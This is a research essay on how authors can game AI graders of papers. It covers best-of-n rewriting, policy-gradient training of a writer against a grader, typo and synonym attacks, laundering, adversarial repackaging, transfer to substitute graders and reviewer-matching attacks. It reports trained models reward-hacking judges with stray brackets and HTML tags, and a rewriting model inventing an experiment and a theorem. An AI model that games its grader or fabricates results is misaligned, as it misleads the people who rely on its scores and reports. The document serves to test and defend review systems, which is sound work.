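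It is unclear whether more searching helps. Li and colleagues took one paper on which the cheap search had failed and spent about 17 times as much on it, which raised its score by another point after an earlier gain of half a point. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, most of the gain from repeated rewriting came by the second round. One paper can't settle the question, but the slow growth in the table of best-of-*n* gains suggests that returns diminish quickly unless the attacker learns from the scores.

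### Training a writer against the grader

A search finds a good wording for one paper, while training can change the writer so that everything it writes afterwards scores better. thatguysaguy's story about the nonsense words describes this method. The update rule needs no gradient through the grader, and a short derivation shows why.

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the writer produces text *y*, and *s*(*y*) the grader's score. The writer's expected score is the sum of *p*(*y*) *s*(*y*) over all possible texts. We want to know how it changes as the writer's weights change. The grader's score for a given text stays the same whatever the writer's weights are, so only *p* varies:

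∇ Σ *p*(*y*) *s*(*y*) = Σ *s*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇*p*(*y*) / *p*(*y*), so ∇*p*(*y*) equals *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*). Substituting gives

∇ E[*s*(*y*)] = E[*s*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)]

where E means the average over texts that the writer produces. This identity is known as the policy gradient. The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the writer's log-probability, and whoever is training the writer has its weights.

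Suppose a writer can end its abstract with either "suggests", which the grader scores 5, or "demonstrates", which it scores 7. The writer picks "demonstrates" with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>), where *w* is a single weight, currently 0, so *p* is 0.5. The expected score is 5 + 2*p*. Increasing *w* raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, so the expected score rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of *w*.

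The trainer can find that number by sampling. When the writer produces "demonstrates", the gradient of log *p* is 0.5, and multiplying by the score of 7 gives 3.5. When it produces "suggests", the gradient is −0.5, and multiplying by the score of 5 gives −2.5. The average of the two products is 0.5, which is correct, but each one is far off. If the trainer subtracts the average score of 6 before multiplying, the products become 1 × 0.5 and −1 × −0.5, which both equal 0.5. Subtracting a constant never biases the answer, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

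A real text has hundreds of words but gets only one score, and there is no way to tell from a high score which words earned it. The procedure therefore makes all of them more likely and relies on later samples to sort out the useful ones, which takes many scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 256, with eight attempts at each question, and subtracted the average score of the eight. At 256 scores a step, 1,000 steps would take 256,000 scores. An author who could get scores only by submitting to arXiv, at 24 papers a year, would need more than 10,000 years. With a private copy of the grader, training is quick. Runs of this kind took Ackermann and colleagues about an hour and a half on eight data-centre chips.

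Random noise in the scores slows training but does not mislead the writer for long, because it averages out over thousands of samples and leaves only what the grader consistently rewards.

### What happened when a small model judged arithmetic

Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to solve school-level word problems, with another language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, as the judge. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer, and the trained model's answer and reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Because the problems have known answers, a simple program could check how often the trained models were actually right.

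The judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The writer had begun to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge gave high scores to wrong answers that contained them.

The damage was worst when the writer was as large as the judge. That writer solved 37.5% of the problems before training with the judge and 1.9% after. The same training raised its score to 72.9% when a program that checked the answers replaced the judge. A writer a third of the size went from 3.0% to 20.7% with the judge and to 52.1% with the program. The smaller writer learned some arithmetic from the judge, but much less than it learned from the program.

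The judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. A grader of research papers has no answer key, and an author's claim of novelty is much harder to check than a sum.

Training penalties could prevent the collapse. With a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before training, the larger writer reached 55.5%. With another penalty, which steered training away from weights where a tiny change would sharply change the score, it reached 67.8%. A preprint server could not impose either penalty, because the authors would be doing the training. But authors have their own reason to stay close to normal prose, because human readers will see the paper too. A writer trained under that constraint would probably settle on exaggerated claims and favourable framing, which are harder to spot than brackets. Unlike the penalised writers, it could not raise the score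 by getting more answers right, because a finished paper's results are fixed.

The experiment supports the main point of thatguysaguy's story, that a weak writer trained only on scores can learn to fool a judge with meaningless symbols. But the judge here was tiny, unlike the one in the story, and stray tags would not fool most current models so easily. The worst results in the experiment also came from runs with no safeguard, whereas thatguysaguy had tried to prevent the hacking.

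Evidence that stronger judges are harder to game is mixed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that within one family of models, weaker judges tended to be gamed faster. It also describes a study in which writers trained on school-level mathematics, against judges without an answer key, passed more often without becoming more accurate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason step by step before scoring with judges that do not. Writers trained against the non-reasoning judges hacked them severely. Writers trained against the reasoning judges also ended up with nearly perfect scores, but a larger model rated their work more and more highly too. The judges had learned from that model's preferences, but it did not score the writers during their training. Its ratings of their work rose slowly for the first 700 to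 1,000 steps and then quickly. The writing may have improved, or the writers may have found tricks that work on both the larger model and the judges it had taught, and the ratings alone don't show which.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a mild tendency in a judge can become a fixed rule in the model trained against it, and that a panel of judges passes on the blind spots its members share. The best-of-16 example helps explain the first finding. Picking the best of 16 drafts can make any particular text at most 16 times as likely as before, so a trick that appears in one draft in a million will still almost never appear. Training has no such limit, because once a trick has turned up and scored well, the model uses it slightly more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

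A search can also find a reusable way to raise scores without changing a model's weights. In his work on grading software, Wahi had an optimiser rewrite the instructions of a model that had to find defects and explain them. The judge that scored the explanations gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The rewritten instructions made every explanation open with a stock paragraph full of those words. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

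An author with one paper has little reason to train a writing model, since 120 reviews, at a cost of a dollar, give a fair chance of a higher score. Training makes more sense for someone who expects to process thousands of papers, such as a company that sells editing to researchers. The company would pay for the grader's scores once, and its customers could use the model without knowing it was trained on them.

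## Testing the grader with edits that leave the science unchanged

Before authors try to game a grader, its operator can test how easily they could do it by editing only a paper's presentation and checking whether the score goes up. Yang and colleagues think that no AI reviewer should influence acceptance decisions until it has passed a test of this kind, and Baumann and colleagues also want conferences to attack their own systems before using them. It is hard to make sure that the edits change nothing else and to tell a real gain in score from chance.

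### How to run the test

The operator should start with a sample of the server's own submissions, including some that moderators declined. Published tests mostly used machine learning papers of at least moderate quality. Yang and colleagues excluded papers with very low scores because they lacked technical substance, but a preprint screen exists mainly to catch such papers.

The next step is to decide what the editor, usually another language model, may change. Yang and colleagues divide a paper's source file into three zones. The editor may rewrite everything in the free zone (the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion) but may not add claims that the original paper does not support. It may rephrase and reorganise the limited zone (the method description and the analysis of results) but must keep the facts. It may not change the fixed zone (the data, tables, figures,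 equations, proofs and numerical results).

A program can partly enforce the rule that edits leave the science unchanged. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* used a program to compare each edited paper's citations, labels, figure files, code and equations with the original. It sent violations back to the editing model for repair and discarded any version that still failed. But a program like this cannot detect when "may improve" has become "improves", so people also need to compare a sample of the papers before and after editing.

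The grader then scores each original several times, which shows how much its scores vary by chance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same paper had an average standard deviation of 0.28 on a ten-point scale. If the grader reviews each version three times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.28 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.23

so a one-point rise for a single paper would be more than four standard errors. Yang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 at a setting that makes a model choose its likeliest words almost every time. A server should measure the noise at the settings it will really use.

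The operator should get fresh reviews of the final version of each paper, because the scores used to choose it during the search are partly luck. The operator should also rescore some papers without editing them, to see how often scores rise by chance, and rewrite others to sound more modest. If modest and boastful rewrites raise scores equally, the gain may come from the rewriting model's prose rather than from the boasting.

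The average change is more informative than the share of papers whose scores rose, because chance gains and losses largely cancel out if the operator picked the papers without looking at their first scores. The number of papers needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across papers. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a small effect, with *d* = 0.2, the operator needs about 200 papers.

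A preprint server's operators also need to know how many papers the edits move across the pass mark. A rise from 7 to 8 makes no difference if the server holds back only papers that score below 4.

### Typos, synonyms and biblical prose

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested very small edits. They asked a model to review the unedited paper, then looked for text that appeared in both the paper and the review, which they took as a sign of what the model had attended to. They altered those passages with five existing attack programs. One introduces typos, one inserts stray punctuation, two swap words for near-synonyms, and one rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible. The programs averaged between 25 and 69 queries to the model per paper, and each kept the version with the highest score.

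The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. The attack success rate is the share of papers whose score rose by at least a set amount. On 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023, it ranged from 71% to 92%, depending on the program and the model. With typos alone, it was 81% to 91%.

However, an attack counted as a success if it raised a paper's total score by only one point. The model gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and the total was their sum. Typos raised the total by 2.6 to 4.4 points on average, or only 0.3 to 0.55 points per score.

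Luck could also explain much of the gain. If each of the eight scores varied independently by about half a point when a model rescored the same text, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The highest of 50 totals for an unedited paper would then beat a typical total by about 3.4 points, the same as the gain with typos on GPT-4o-mini. Lin and colleagues don't report rescoring unedited papers as a control. Their significance test compared the winning versions with the originals, so it cannot separate the effect of the edits from that of picking the best of many tries.

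Some of the edits also changed the science. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a synonym program replaced "implicit" with "explicit" in the name of a technical task. That program's edits still averaged 0.98 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, so a server should not rely on such a measure to confirm that the content is intact.

Lin and colleagues also asked 31 graduate students to look for the edits. When the students knew that a paper contained planted typos, they found the right paragraph 96% of the time, but they did so only 8% of the time for one of the synonym programs. When asked which of two papers had been edited, they picked the one with typos 62% of the time and often said they could not tell.

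### A single automatic rewrite

An author can also skip the search and ask a language model to rewrite the whole paper once. Baumann and colleagues call this paper laundering. They gave a model the paper's source file and an AI review of it, asked for a version that would score higher, and sent the result back to the AI reviewer. Laundering one paper cost about $0.25.

Baumann and colleagues used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and tried every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across these 24 conditions, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they did not select papers by their scores or keep the best of several attempts. But the gain is small, since neighbouring verdicts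 on their scale, such as "reject" and "marginally below the acceptance threshold", are two points apart.

GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's did. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewrites more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that models favour text from their own model family.

Hatzel and colleagues object that laundering was supposed to be cosmetic but that the prompts did not enforce this. They are right, because the prompts included instructions to fix every weakness listed in the review and to add missing comparisons and details of the method. The rewriting model could not run experiments, so it sometimes made things up. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with accuracy figures, and another had a new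 theorem without a proof in the original.

The 0.45 points therefore reflect both rewording and invented content. A preprint server should worry about both but needs to test them separately, because a moderator can ask an author for evidence of an experiment but not for evidence of a confident tone. Laundering is still a realistic test of what careless authors will do, since someone who submits a model's rewrite without reading it will submit the invented content too.

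### Ten rounds of small edits

Hatzel and colleagues ran a stricter version on their 984 computational linguistics papers. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper and then proposed one edit based on its review, choosing from a list of permitted types such as clarifying, simplifying or restructuring. A second copy of the model checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the text to be replaced appeared in the paper. They compared three sets of instructions and also rescored the unedited papers ten times. The table shows how scores on a five-point scale changed by the end.

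| Instructions to the editor | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Adapted from the laundering prompt | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but also for 27% of papers without any edits. The edits therefore account for about nine more rises and six fewer falls per hundred papers. The difference was larger among papers that had been rejected in review, where 42% rose with cosmetic edits and 26% without them.

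The adapted laundering prompt left out the instructions that might have led to substantive changes, and its effect was too small to pass Hatzel and colleagues' test of significance. This suggests that invention produced some of the gain from laundering. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models and the scale were different, and one small edit per round may achieve less than rewriting a whole paper. The stricter prompt also did better than the looser one, which is odd because both allowed the same types of edit. It may have done better because it led to more restructuring.

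Allowing the editor to fabricate helped less than Hatzel and colleagues had expected. Scores rose about as often as with cosmetic editing but fell more often. The editor could have invented better numbers, but it nearly always described additional experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training held it back from inventing results. The result doesn't show that graders are good at catching fabrication, since Jiang and colleagues' entirely invented papers, which did not have to fit around real results, often passed.

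A determined author could probably raise the score more than the experiment did. Each round of the experiment built on the previous version even if that version's score had dropped, whereas an author would go back to the better one.

### Adversarial repackaging

Yang and colleagues' attack, adversarial repackaging, uses the grader's feedback to revise a paper over up to eight rounds. A language model reads three reviews of the paper and lists the recurring complaints. It then chooses from more than 20 ways to change the presentation, edits the parts of the paper it is allowed to change, and produces a new PDF. The grader reviews the new version three times, and a judge model compares these reviews with the original ones. The system keeps the new version only if the praise has clearly increased, the criticism has not become much harsher, and the combined result beats the best version so far.

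The papers were arXiv preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The same model served as both editor and grader, and the grader followed ICLR's official guidelines.

| Grader | Original score | After repackaging | Average gain | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
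| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Repackaging raised scores by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Yang and colleagues also had the three models score 64 papers from earlier ICLR conferences, and the accepted papers averaged 0.9 to 1.2 points more than the rejected ones. The average gain from repackaging was therefore about as large as the gap between accepted and rejected papers.

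Luck explains little of the gains. If the edits had no effect, the best of eight rounds would still beat a typical round by about 0.23 points with Sonnet 4 as the grader, and by less with the other two. The gains also partly carried over to graders that had not guided the editing.

On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues compared repackaging with simpler methods. A single laundering rewrite raised scores by 0.33 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5. An agent that revised the paper for eight rounds, using a fixed set of common improvements and no adversarial goal, raised them by 0.90 and 0.55. Repackaging raised them by 1.53 and 1.02. An author who kept revising in response to AI reviews, without trying to game them, might therefore get more than half of the benefit of repackaging.

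The edits may not have left the science unchanged. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and judged how well five aspects of the content matched. Only 20 pairs met Yang and colleagues' threshold for preserved meaning. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2, the results 1.60, and the conclusions and main claims 0.97. Yang and colleagues regard this as consistent with unchanged science because the differences were mostly in the framing. But reviewers also judge a paper's claims, and the rules did not allow the editor to add unsupported ones. If the edits expanded the claims without adding evidence, a good grader should have lowered the score. The 1.60 for results is more worrying because it suggests that some edits changed how the papers reported their findings.

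When a paper's weaknesses were concrete gaps in its experiments, such as using only one dataset, repackaging raised scores mostly in the first few rounds, and they levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. In ICLR's guidelines, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so this limit would keep many of these papers out of a conference. It would give a preprint server little protection, because the server's pass mark would have to be much lower. For example, a server that held papers scoring below 4 would have held a typical paper in the Sonnet 4 experiment before repackaging and passed it afterwards.

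### What moved the scores

Yang and colleagues recorded how often the system kept a round's edits as the new best version. It kept the edits from 31% of all rounds, but from 49% of rounds that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 45% of rounds that expanded the discussion of existing results. Rounds that polished sentences (28%), reformatted tables (30%) or set out a method in a formal algorithm box (27%) did no better than average. The researchers conclude that reframing a paper works better than polishing it.

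These figures can't prove that the reframing caused the gains, because the system chose its edits to suit each paper and often made several in one round. Deleting self-deprecating words such as "modest" and "preliminary", one of the simplest edits, also did well. The system kept 40% of the rounds that included it, although Yang and colleagues class it as surface editing.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* provides better causal evidence because it changed one feature at a time, in both directions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers, and five models reviewed the rewritten versions: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The table gives the average change in the overall score.

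| Feature | Bolder version | Change | Opposite version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 |
| Novelty | Assertive | +0.19 | Cautious | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broad | +0.14 | Narrow | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Signposted | +0.19 | Woven into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical language | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 |

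The graders responded to how strongly a paper presented its evidence, originality and reach, and hardly at all to wording as such. A strict review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the graders less sensitive to these edits, so a preprint server can't solve the problem by telling its model to be harsh.

The averages combine models with very different results. Emphasising the evidence raised scores by 0.93 points in the most favourable combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. Making all six bold changes at once raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 was the rewriter but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 was. Showing the rewriter a review of its work before the last rewrite was no more reliable than asking for another rewrite without one. Yang and colleagues' feedback loop did succeed, but much of its advantage may have come from discarding versions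 that did worse.

Yang and colleagues found that it was easier to increase praise than to remove criticism. According to the judge model, praise grew in 86% of rounds, while criticism softened in 68% and became harsher in the other 32%. Criticism became harsher in about one in six of the rounds in which the score rose. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the graders, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. However, given only the text of two human reviews with very different scores, it usually identified the more favourable one.

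An operator should record the grader's criticisms during the test as well as its scores. If the grader makes the same serious criticisms after the edits but gives a higher score, moderators would learn more from the criticisms than from the score.

One paper's score in the experiment rose from 3 to 6 after repackaging. The paper proposed a way to measure how well a method compresses complex data into fewer dimensions, and tested the measure on two datasets and five methods. Sonnet 4.5's first review listed six weaknesses. After repackaging, three had disappeared and the other three were milder, although the datasets, methods and numerical results were the same.

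The first review criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The editor described them as "complementary data regimes", and the second review repeated that phrase as praise while keeping a softer version of the criticism. The first review also said the theory was not rigorous enough. The editor restated a relationship already in the paper as a formal proposition, and the second review asked only for deeper analysis. The editor also added some minor limitations to the paper, and the two weaknesses that appeared only in the second review were both among them.

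At least one change in that review was reasonable. Sonnet 4.5 had criticised the paper for not analysing how much computation the method needed, and the editor added such an analysis to the discussion, which was a good reason to drop the criticism. Yang and colleagues still count it among the weaknesses that vanished without a scientific fix. The dataset example is more convincing because renaming two datasets gives the reader no new information about whether the measure works.

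### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

The edited papers may be better than the originals. A paper that explains how it differs from earlier work is more useful than one that leaves readers to find out, and conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the higher scores reflected more than clarity. For the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6, the grader also raised its separate mark for scientific contribution from 2 to 3 out of 4, even though the contribution was the same.

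The results of changing one feature at a time also count against the objection. Plainer technical language and simpler sentences made almost no difference to the score, though they should have raised it if the graders were rewarding clarity. More cautious claims lowered the score by about a third of a point, even though caution doesn't make a paper harder to understand and often makes it more accurate.

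But the objection may hold for some edits. A grader might fail to account for an important comparison in a table unless the text points it out. In that case, the higher score after the edit is more accurate. The server still has a problem, because two authors with equally good research would get different scores if only one knew how to write for the grader.

Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering involves no human oversight and that authors are responsible for whatever a model adds to their papers. Both points are true, but they don't settle whether a clearer paper deserves its score. Baumann and colleagues also worry that everyone's writing will converge on the style the grader scores highly. The similarity between different papers, measured from the text of their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after laundering.

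Human reviewers could help settle the matter by scoring both versions of each paper, but none of the teams that tested typos, laundering, ten-round editing or repackaging asked them to. Lin and colleagues had students look for tampering, and Yang and colleagues had annotators compare the content. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both versions of many papers.

A preprint server is well placed to test whether reframing a paper sways human moderators as much as it changes the grader's results. It could randomly give each moderator either the original or the edited version, so that nobody sees both, and compare the change in the moderators' decisions with the change in the grader's. If the two changes are similar, the grader is no easier to fool than the people it would assist. If only the grader's results change, the higher scores are mostly a result of gaming. Human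 judgments vary so much that the study would probably need hundreds of papers.

### The prediction about grammatical mistakes

Lin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing thatguysaguy's prediction that a few grammatical mistakes would earn top marks from an open model, since two of their graders were open-weight models. Even after searching for the most effective typos, they raised those two graders' scores by an average of only 0.3 to 0.45 points out of 10, and some of that gain was probably luck. No attack in these experiments brought average scores close to the maximum, and the most successful edits made papers sound more confident and complete.

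Much more evidence supports the broader worry behind the prediction, that authors can easily raise a score without improving the research. The gains are typically between a few tenths of a point and 1.5 points, which matters most for papers just below the pass mark.

Newer models may be harder to game, but the evidence is thin. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat more resistant than Sonnet 4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest graders tested. The experiment that included them found smaller gains, but it did not search for the best version of each paper, so the result doesn't show that these models would withstand repackaging. None of the tests included GPT-6 Astra.

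Nobody in these experiments trained a writer against the grader, as the commenter had done. They used existing models or simple editing programs, with at most a few dozen tries per paper, so a trained writer might still find something as strange as the nonsense words.

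## Whether to publish the model

The operators of a preprint server that runs a grader have to decide how much to tell authors about it. They could publish the weights and the prompt, name a closed model but keep the prompt secret, or not disclose the model at all. The evidence so far points to a much smaller difference in safety between open and closed models than thatguysaguy suggested on Hacker News when predicting that authors could trivially game an open one.

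### What an author can do

| Arrangement | Gradients through the grader | Private rehearsal | Main limit on rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights and prompt | Yes | On the exact grader | Hardware |
| Known closed model, secret prompt | No | On the same model, with a guessed prompt | The vendor's fees |
| Undisclosed model | No | On models that may resemble the grader | Not knowing how close the match is |

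If the server publishes the model's weights and the prompt, an author can run the same grader on draft after draft, compute gradients through it, or train a writing model against it. If the server only names a closed model, an author can pay the vendor to use it and guess at the server's prompt. If the server doesn't disclose the model, the author has to guess that too. In the last two cases, the author could still compute gradients through an open-weight model, but it would not be the model that grades the paper. An author who doesn't test drafts on any model can only submit and wait, at most 24 times a year under arXiv's cap.

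### Whether open weights make gaming trivial

The largest known score gains from editing papers did not require gradients. Kaneko's search over abstracts used only the reviews that closed models returned, and the attacker in Yang and colleagues' repackaging experiment saw neither the grader's weights nor its internal prompt. But none of the teams that edited papers tried computing gradients through a grader, so we don't know how much further gradients could raise scores.

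*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) compared the two approaches on shorter texts. The judges scored summaries of news articles and replies in a conversation from 1 to 5. The attack added a short phrase to the end of a text, meant to raise the score of any text. A program built the phrase one word at a time, up to four words, each time adding the word from an English word list that raised the average score most. When the judge was FlanT5-XL, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, the phrases raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies. The phrases were mostly strings of rare superlatives, which a moderator would notice at once.

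Raina and colleagues then tried to improve the phrases with GCG, the gradient attack on chatbots, but it made them worse. The average rank of a summary with the phrase attached went from 1.03 to 2.42 among 16 summaries of the same article, where 1 is the best. For replies, the average rank among six went from 1.07 to 3.56. GCG had almost no room to help because the phrases were already nearly perfect, and the judge was a small model that is now old. The test shows that an attacker can fool a judge almost completely without gradients, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless.

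The word-by-word search needed a great many scorings, because it tested each candidate word on 40 training summaries and an English word list has many thousands of words. That is easy with a private copy of the judge but impossible with 24 submissions a year. Keeping a judge secret therefore protects it mainly by preventing authors from testing on it, and the value of secrecy depends on how well they can test on a different model instead.

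### Rehearsing on a substitute

Conferences faced a version of this problem before they used language models to write reviews. Many use a program to match papers with reviewers, and an author who controlled the match could pick friendly reviewers. In *No more Reviewer #2* (2023), Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues attacked one such program, Autobid, in a simulated security conference with 165 reviewers and 32 real papers.

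Autobid counts the words in a paper and estimates what share of the paper belongs to each of a set of topics. It does the same for each reviewer's past publications. The match between reviewer *r* and paper *x* is

*b*(*r*, *x*) = θ<sub>*r*</sub> · θ<sub>*x*</sub>

where θ<sub>*r*</sub> and θ<sub>*x*</sub> are the two lists of topic shares, so the match is strongest when both concentrate on the same topics. In the simulation, the five reviewers with the highest values got the paper. The attack searched for changes in word counts that would move a chosen reviewer into or out of the top five, then edited the paper to produce those counts. The edits included extra references, synonyms, misspellings and hidden text that only software reads.

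In tests by Eisenhofer and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge, meaning the trained topic model and the reviewers' publications, succeeded 99.7% of the time. This typically took about 700 word changes to bring in a reviewer and 1,000 to remove one, in papers that averaged about 7,600 words. Even with full access, the attacker had no gradients to use, because this kind of topic model doesn't provide them. When the researchers limited the number of visible changes to the text, success fell to about 41%. Only one of the 12 people who reviewed a paper edited this way rated it as suspicious.

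One attacker knew that the conference used Autobid and who the reviewers were, but had neither the trained model nor its training papers. The attacker collected the reviewers' publications from public sources and trained substitute models on them. Two models trained on the same papers can differ considerably, so the attacker tuned each submission against eight substitutes at once. The edits added a chosen reviewer up to 90% of the time and removed one up to 81% of the time.

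Hiding the training papers did not prevent the attack, which succeeded 78.0% of the time when the substitutes learned from exactly the same papers as the real system and 82.8% when they shared none. However, the attacker had to make far larger edits to be confident of success. The median number of changed words rose from 1,990 with one substitute to 7,556 with eight, about the length of a whole paper. Edits on that scale required hidden text, which a server can check for. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) later studied how authors and reviewers can cooperate to exploit this kind of matching.

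Transfer was less reliable in Raina and colleagues' experiment. The four-word phrase they found with FlanT5-XL raised the average summary score given by Llama 2 7B, another open-weight model, from 3.74 to 4.44. But it slightly lowered the scores given by Mistral 7B (1.92 to 1.83) and GPT-3.5 (3.76 to 3.52). Longer phrases could also be too specific to the substitute model. When GPT-3.5 scored replies, three words raised the average from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Searching for a phrase on Llama 2 directly worked at least as well as transferring one, so having the real judge was still an advantage.

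*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) later tested ten judge models against 15 attacks and found no model family that resisted all of them. Several attacks worked across many models and tasks. But the standard attacks had limited effect on another system, PAI-Judge, so a ready-made attack can fail on a particular judge.

### Transfer between paper graders

A more confident account of a paper's contribution raises its score with many models, while an odd phrase may exploit a quirk of only one. Yang and colleagues repackaged papers for one grader, then had the other graders review them. The table shows the average gain in score, out of 10.

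| Repackaged for | Scored by Sonnet 4 | Scored by Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Edits raised a paper's score by an average of 1.42 points when it went to the grader they were made for and by 0.88 points, about 62% as much, when it went to another. An author who chose the right substitute grader would keep more of the gain. For each grader, edits made for the better of the two substitutes raised the score 84% to 89% as much as edits made for the grader itself, while edits made for the worse substitute raised it 11% to 66% as much.

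These percentages are rough. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/15, as five papers with three reviews each would produce, so the sample was probably very small. The same model also served as both substitute grader and editor, so GPT-5-mini's edits may have done badly with Sonnet 4.5 because GPT-5-mini is a weaker editor, rather than because the two models score papers differently.

A secret prompt seems to offer even less protection. Yang and colleagues took papers edited to raise their scores from Sonnet 4.5 under ICLR's reviewing guidelines, and had the same model score them under the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines. The edits raised scores by 1.20 points on ICLR's scale of 1 to 10, and by 0.60 and 0.53 points on the NeurIPS and ICML scales of 1 to 6, which is 13%, 12% and 11% of each scale's range. This weakens King and Worthington's suggestion that an editor could rely on private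 prompts after authors have revised against a public one. But all three conferences ask reviewers for similar judgments, and the same edits might not raise scores under a prompt for checking only whether a particular proof is valid.

The laundering experiment by Baumann and colleagues also tested rewriters with a reviewer from another company, although it is a weaker test of transfer because each paper got a single rewrite with no repeated tuning. More scores rose than fell in all six pairings of two GPT rewriters with three reviewers, one of which was Claude. GPT-5.4's rewrites gained more than GPT-5.1's even when GPT-5.1 was the reviewer, so using a stronger model to rewrite a paper may help an author more than using the same model as the reviewer.

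### What publication offers

Outside researchers can look for weaknesses in a published grader before authors exploit them. Eisenhofer and colleagues studied Autobid because the code of the more widely used matching system was not public. They then told the operators of conference reviewing systems about the attack and possible countermeasures, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to release the prompts, model versions and other details of any AI they use in reviewing, so that others can check it for bias. They point out that routine configuration choices can change how well an AI reviewer appears to perform, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret without those details.

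Publishing the model also gives authors more equal access to it. Tan argues that closed reviewing tools favour researchers at wealthy institutions, and that open ones let anyone get feedback repeatedly, adapt the tool to their field and correct its faults. This is a strong argument for publishing a tool that gives advice, but if the tool screens submissions, repeated feedback also lets authors revise a paper until it passes. Publishing the weights would not make access fully equal, since a large model needs expensive hardware. A preprint server could reduce that gap by letting authors check drafts for free, but this would give everyone unlimited black-box access to the model.

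Tan's tool has public code and prompts, but the version Tan tested ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that outsiders can't keep from changing. If the vendor of such a model updates or withdraws it after the server has chosen a pass mark, which may happen, the old error rates would no longer apply.

A server that holds the weights avoids this problem and doesn't have to send manuscripts to an outside company. Confidentiality matters less for preprints than for journal submissions, because most preprints will soon be public anyway, but a declined paper may contain ideas that its author has not published elsewhere. The server gets both benefits even if it never tells anyone which model it runs.

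Authors can reproduce a verdict only if the server publishes the model. An author whose paper the server has held could then run the grader and see whether it gives the same answer. They would need the weights, the prompt, the program that converts the PDF and the settings that control random word choice. Even then, small numerical differences between computers could change a borderline score. Also, if the grader is fixed, any trick that authors discover will keep working until the server replaces the grader.

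### What secrecy offers

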